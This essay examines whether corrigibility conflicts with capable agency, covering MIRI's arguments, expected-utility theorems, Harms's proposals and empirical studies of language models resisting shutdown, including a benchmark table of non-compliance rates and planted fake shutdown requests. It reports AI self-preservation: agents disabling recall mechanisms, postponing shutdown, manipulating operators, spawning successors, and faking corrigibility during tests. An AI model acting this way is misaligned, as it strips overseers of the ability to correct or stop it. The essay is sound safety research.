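An agent with fully coherent preferences can leave its shutdown button alone, so any deep conflict between corrigibility and capable agency must come from something other than the axioms. Yudkowsky has long argued that there is such a conflict. In a 2021 conversation, he said that it is very hard for a system to "exhibit any coherent planning behavior" that lets people shut it off without also giving it a reason to manipulate them into doing so, and by coherent planning he meant having a consistent utility function. In 2022, in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he made the broader claim that "corrigibility is anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", meaning reasoning that chooses actions for their results.

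The broadest version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. According to MIRI's supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (excerpted in the 2025 online post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*), corrigibility "actively runs counter to the kinds of machinery that underlie powerful domain-general intelligence". Harms, also at MIRI, thinks the word is badly chosen. He takes it to mean "opposed to instrumental convergence", the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying on and acquiring resources.

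These statements could mean that no expected-utility maximizer is corrigible, which a proof could settle. They could mean that corrigibility conflicts with the way any capable agent gets around obstacles, whatever form its preferences take. Or they could mean that corrigible agents are possible but training for competence tends to produce agents that are not corrigible.

### Proofs about expected-utility maximizers

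The claim that corrigibility is against the nature of all expected-utility maximizers is false. Two counterexamples are the fact-discovering agent with a penalty for manipulation and Nayebi's assistant in the single-round off-switch game. Harms also considers his own proposal for corrigible agents compatible with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. To make the claim true, we have to restrict the agent's preferences, as the existing proofs do. For example, Turner's agent cares only about its final location, and Thornley's is indifferent to whether it tried to manipulate the button.

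A narrower version of the claim is that a utility function for corrigible behavior would have to be extremely complicated. One reader of the 2021 conversation interpreted Yudkowsky this way and doubted the claim, because a system that already understands the world might need only a short addition to its goal to rule out manipulation. Yudkowsky's argument does not seem to depend on complexity. He has granted that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than human values as a whole, but he expects this core to be very hard to find by training on human-labeled examples.

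*Simplifying Corrigibility*, an online essay, calls a property "anti-natural" if a ranking of end states cannot straightforwardly capture it. It argues that building obedient successors is not anti-natural in this sense, so designers can write it directly into the agent's goal. Harms doubts that anti-naturality in this sense explains why corrigibility is hard. He expects it to be easy to train a gridworld agent to eat all the apples and never walk within five cells of a flag, even though the final state doesn't show where the agent has walked. Similarly, engineers can reward a robot for each backflip, although no snapshot of the world shows how many it has done.

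*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent all updates to its goal without losing any reward. It then myopically maximizes this predicted reward, one step at a time. Preventing an update gains it nothing, since the predictions already assume that no update will happen. The predictions can cover rewards far in the future even though the agent's objective covers only the current step, which addresses Thornley's doubt that an agent without foresight could be useful. According to the paper, the resulting goals perform as well as any corrigible goal can and discourage deliberate self-modification. In its experiments, they led to corrigible behavior in gridworlds and in language models prompted with them.

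MIRI's confidence comes partly from failed attempts to solve the problem. It held workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, and nobody found a good solution. MIRI now says the shutdown button stood for the more general problem of how an agent can learn, by observing people, one more yes-or-no fact about what it should want. Such an agent might remove the mechanism that adjusts its preferences, or manipulate people into stating preferences that are easy to satisfy. It might also work out in advance what it would eventually learn, then ignore people who say the learning has gone wrong. MIRI argues that if there were a natural design for correctable agents, simple models should show some trace of it.

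A failed search is evidence only about the designs it covered. One commenter on the 2025 post would want to see about twenty papers, each weakening the assumptions in a different way and describing how to escape the resulting impossibility theorem. Thornley has done some of this work. He uses theorems to trace the difficulty of keeping an agent neutral about shutdown to Completeness, and he argues that designers can drop that axiom.

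Another commenter defended MIRI by arguing that abandoning expected utility makes the problem harder, because designers would have to build a useful agent without that foundation. The commenter thought this less promising than finding a clever trick for expected-utility maximizers. A critic replied that this was a reasonable starting assumption, but that the impossibility results and the record of failed attempts suggest no such trick exists. The defender's argument is somewhat weaker now that POST has a training method and a rule for choosing between lotteries. But expected-utility theory has been studied for much longer, and some known problems with neutral agents, such as their indifference to the threat of shutdown, come from the same property that makes them shutdownable.

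The commenters also disagreed about how far to trust conclusions drawn from expected-utility theory. A defender compared the theory to Newton's theory of gravity, which is imperfect but has made many accurate predictions. Critics replied that physicists know where Newton's theory fails, but nobody can predict as reliably how humans, companies and language models depart from expected utility. One critic thought a better theory would start from the fact that computation uses physical resources, because a perfect expected-utility maximizer would need more computation than its universe could supply.

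### Steering around obstacles

MIRI makes a broader argument without mentioning axioms. A system that solves difficult problems must find strategies its programmers did not anticipate, and must keep looking when the obvious route is blocked. According to MIRI, the same kind of thinking leads the system to find ways around any safeguards that make a goal harder to achieve.

Suppose a delivery robot ranks plans by the chance that the package arrives. On the usual route this chance is 95 percent, because the office might call the robot back. Disabling its phone raises the chance to 99 percent, so the robot disables it. If engineers forbid this, the robot takes a route through tunnels without reception, where the chance is 98 percent. The robot has no separate preference against being recalled. It finds both plans the same way it would find a detour around a closed road.

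This argument is more general than the proofs about expected utility, since it requires only that the robot prefer delivery to recall and a higher chance of delivery to a lower one. But the problem comes from how the robot ranks its plans as well as from its skill at finding them. Suppose the tunnels add ten minutes to the trip. A robot that satisfied Neutrality would compare the two routes separately for the case where it is recalled and the case where it isn't. The tunnels waste ten minutes in both cases, so it would take the usual route. It could still be as good as the original robot at finding detours around closed roads.

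MIRI expects special exceptions for correction to be fragile, and says that damaging an AI's steering in only one place is as hard as damaging its probabilities that way. Armstrong's agent, for example, acts as if nobody could ever press its button, and this one distortion leads it to build an arm that presses the button after a coin lands tails. Neutrality changes how an agent ranks all its plans instead of adding an exception for certain actions, but it can still lead the agent to build a robot that reduces the chance of shutdown.

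Neutrality also provides only part of corrigibility. Harms points out that an agent making paperclips could burn the biosphere for energy without trying to resist shutdown. It might also create an agent that maximizes money, because that is easier than creating one that satisfies POST. In one example, a paperclip agent needs 99,000 keystrokes to write a successor with Thornley's incomplete preferences, but only 55,000 to write an ordinary maximizer. If the agent works on an unsecured server and nobody notices in time, shutting down the original agent will not stop its successor.

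Capable planning also requires something like corrigibility. Suppose a restaurant chef sends an assistant to buy tomatoes, then learns that the customers want soup without them. An assistant who insisted on buying them anyway would get in the chef's way. Similarly, an agent that pursues money as a means to another goal must be able to stop when money no longer helps. Harms agrees that this puts pressure on the parts of an agent to accept correction from the whole. But the parts accept it only for the sake of a shared goal, and the same chef might be willing to cheat a taxi driver in another city. Harms thinks the important question is whether an AI can remain like a part of a larger system once it is far more powerful than the people directing it.

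Shah sees the off-switch game and related models as evidence that corrigibility is not so unnatural, because an agent that is uncertain what people want can plan well and still accept many corrections. He compares such an agent to a parent who is much more capable than their child but stops doing something when the child cries in pain. His critic replied that the parent has learned a new fact and has not changed what they ultimately want. Parents also overrule children when they think they know better, and an AI that could predict people's interests very well might do the same to adults. The example therefore shows that a capable agent can accept correction while other people know something it doesn't, but it is weak evidence about an agent whose goal has gone wrong.

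### What training selects for

Harms's own version of the claim is about how training shapes an agent. Some habits of thought, such as keeping track of scarce resources and bottlenecks, help with almost any task, so training that rewards competence tends to produce them. If a goal requires an agent to think in the opposite way, for example by considering only its immediate surroundings, engineers have to work against this tendency. Harms concludes that "minds with anti-natural goals are possible, but harder to produce using known methods".

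This would be a serious obstacle only if the pressure to resist correction grew faster than engineers' ability to counter it. None of the theorems measures that pressure. Krakovna and Kramar's result comes closest, but it assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. The POST experiments suggest that training can change whether an agent has a reason to influence its shutdown, though they used small agents and language models.

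One commenter on the 2025 post made a rough projection, supposing that each time the length of task an AI can complete doubles, the training needed to keep it corrigible also doubles, while total training grows by a factor of 1.5. After ten doublings, corrigibility's share of training would have to be (2/1.5)¹⁰, or about 18, times as large. The commenter thought companies could manage this because they now put little effort into corrigibility, but still saw at least a 15 percent chance that corrigibility would become much worse. The projection assumes that more training keeps working. MIRI's main worry is that it won't, because an agent may learn behavior that looks corrigible in training but diverges from corrigibility when the agent becomes more capable.

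### Making corrigibility the goal

Most of the designs so far give the agent some other goal and try to stop that goal from interfering with correction. Harms instead proposes training agents whose only ultimate goal is that a particular person or group, the principal, can correct them. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) uses a request for pictures of cats to illustrate how such an agent would do ordinary work. The agent doesn't care about cats, but it understands that giving orders is one of the ways the principal corrects it, and that disobeying even once would take away some of that power. It therefore checks that drawing is unlikely to have bad side effects and begins, mentioning that it will use up art supplies and asking whether there is a less expensive way.

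Harms contrasts this goal with two similar ones. An agent that aims to come to want what its principal wants might kill everyone and preserve only a record of the principal's brain, so that nobody could shut it down before it finished learning. An agent that wants to help the principal get what they want might make the principal want something easy to provide, such as paperclips. Harms thinks that adding conditions against manipulation and recklessness to the second goal leads either to corrigibility or to something more complicated.

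The First Theorem doesn't apply to an agent with Harms's goal, because the agent cares whether it has interfered with the principal's control. The agent also has no separate goal, such as discovering facts, that might outweigh its aversion to manipulation. But this doesn't resolve Thornley's doubt that engineers can reliably instill such complex preferences.

Harms hopes that approximate corrigibility would be good enough to start with. A nearly corrigible agent would probably help people find and fix its remaining faults, so repeated correction would bring it closer still. Harms calls this an attractor basin. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano holds a similar view but, according to Harms, expects corrigibility to emerge without direct training. Harms thinks engineers must aim for it and nothing else.

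Yudkowsky reads Christiano as arguing that a person who wanted to be corrigible toward an alien would not find this very hard, so engineers might train an AI that wants to be corrigible toward us and have it help build others. Yudkowsky objects that natural selection favored reproductive success but did not produce people who care mainly about it. He also argues that people trained to respect a strange alien that eats babies would stop deferring to it as they thought more carefully about their own values, however strong the training.

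*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes a similar point by comparing corrigibility to rule utilitarianism, the view that one should follow the rules that lead to the best results. A rule utilitarian who becomes sure that breaking a rule would do more good has a reason to break it. Likewise, an agent that defers because it thinks it may be flawed has less reason to defer as it learns more and corrects its own thinking. This is a strong objection to deference as a means to good results, but it has less force against Harms's agent, which would value the principal's ability to correct it even if it thought it had no flaws left. It would be hard to know that training had produced such an agent because, as another critic pointed out, an agent with a different goal might behave just as corrigibly during tests to pass them.

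Harms does not claim to have settled the matter. There are theoretical arguments that a nearly corrigible agent would become fully corrigible, and others that it would become incorrigible. He thinks researchers have to test which tendency is stronger and hope that the result also holds for superintelligence. He considers this so risky that he would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

### How language models respond to shutdown requests

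Schlatter and colleagues found strong shutdown resistance in three of thirteen language models, and clearer instructions eliminated it in the DeepMind follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025). Thorstad reports that it also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. He also cautions against drawing broad conclusions from a single task. A researcher at Palisade Research, which ran the original experiment, objected that confusion doesn't fully explain the resistance. Harder math problems made almost no difference to it, and the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown came from the developer instead of the user.

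In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software tasks and had seven models respond. The models could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or check a signature confirming who had sent the request. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2. In recorded sessions with real developers, the rate was 1.4 percent. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2. Its last column covers fake requests hidden in files or other data that the model read, where stopping was the mistake.

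| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

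Doubt about who was asking seems to explain much of the non-compliance, since most models complied far more often when they could check. It doesn't explain all of it, because in the sessions with real developers, about 61 percent of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request. In one benchmark test, Kimi K3 verified a request but postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished work.

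MIRI sees a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences as an example of what MIRI had predicted for over a decade. A commenter replied that, in a follow-up study, differences in capability mostly did not explain which models behaved this way. This counts against the simple prediction that models resist more as they become more capable. Another commenter argued that a model's behavior in an obvious test reveals little about what it would do in a real situation. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The estimates averaged about 95 and 97 percent for the two benchmarks, 79 percent for the developer sessions, and 81 percent for transcripts of real use. The two models therefore rated the developer sessions as no more likely to be tests than real use.

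None of these results can confirm Thornley's theorems, which apply only to agents that meet certain conditions. Nobody has shown that these models have transitive preferences between lotteries, satisfy Better Chances or are indifferent to whether they have manipulated a button. A model may ignore a request because it follows its original instructions too literally, or comply because it violates one of the conditions. Biyani and colleagues also tested only how models respond to a request that has already arrived. As they point out, a model that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant. The First Theorem is about that kind of manipulation. To find out whether the theorem applies to a model, researchers would have to test whether its choices between lotteries meet each condition, and then see what it does when it can influence whether anyone makes the request.
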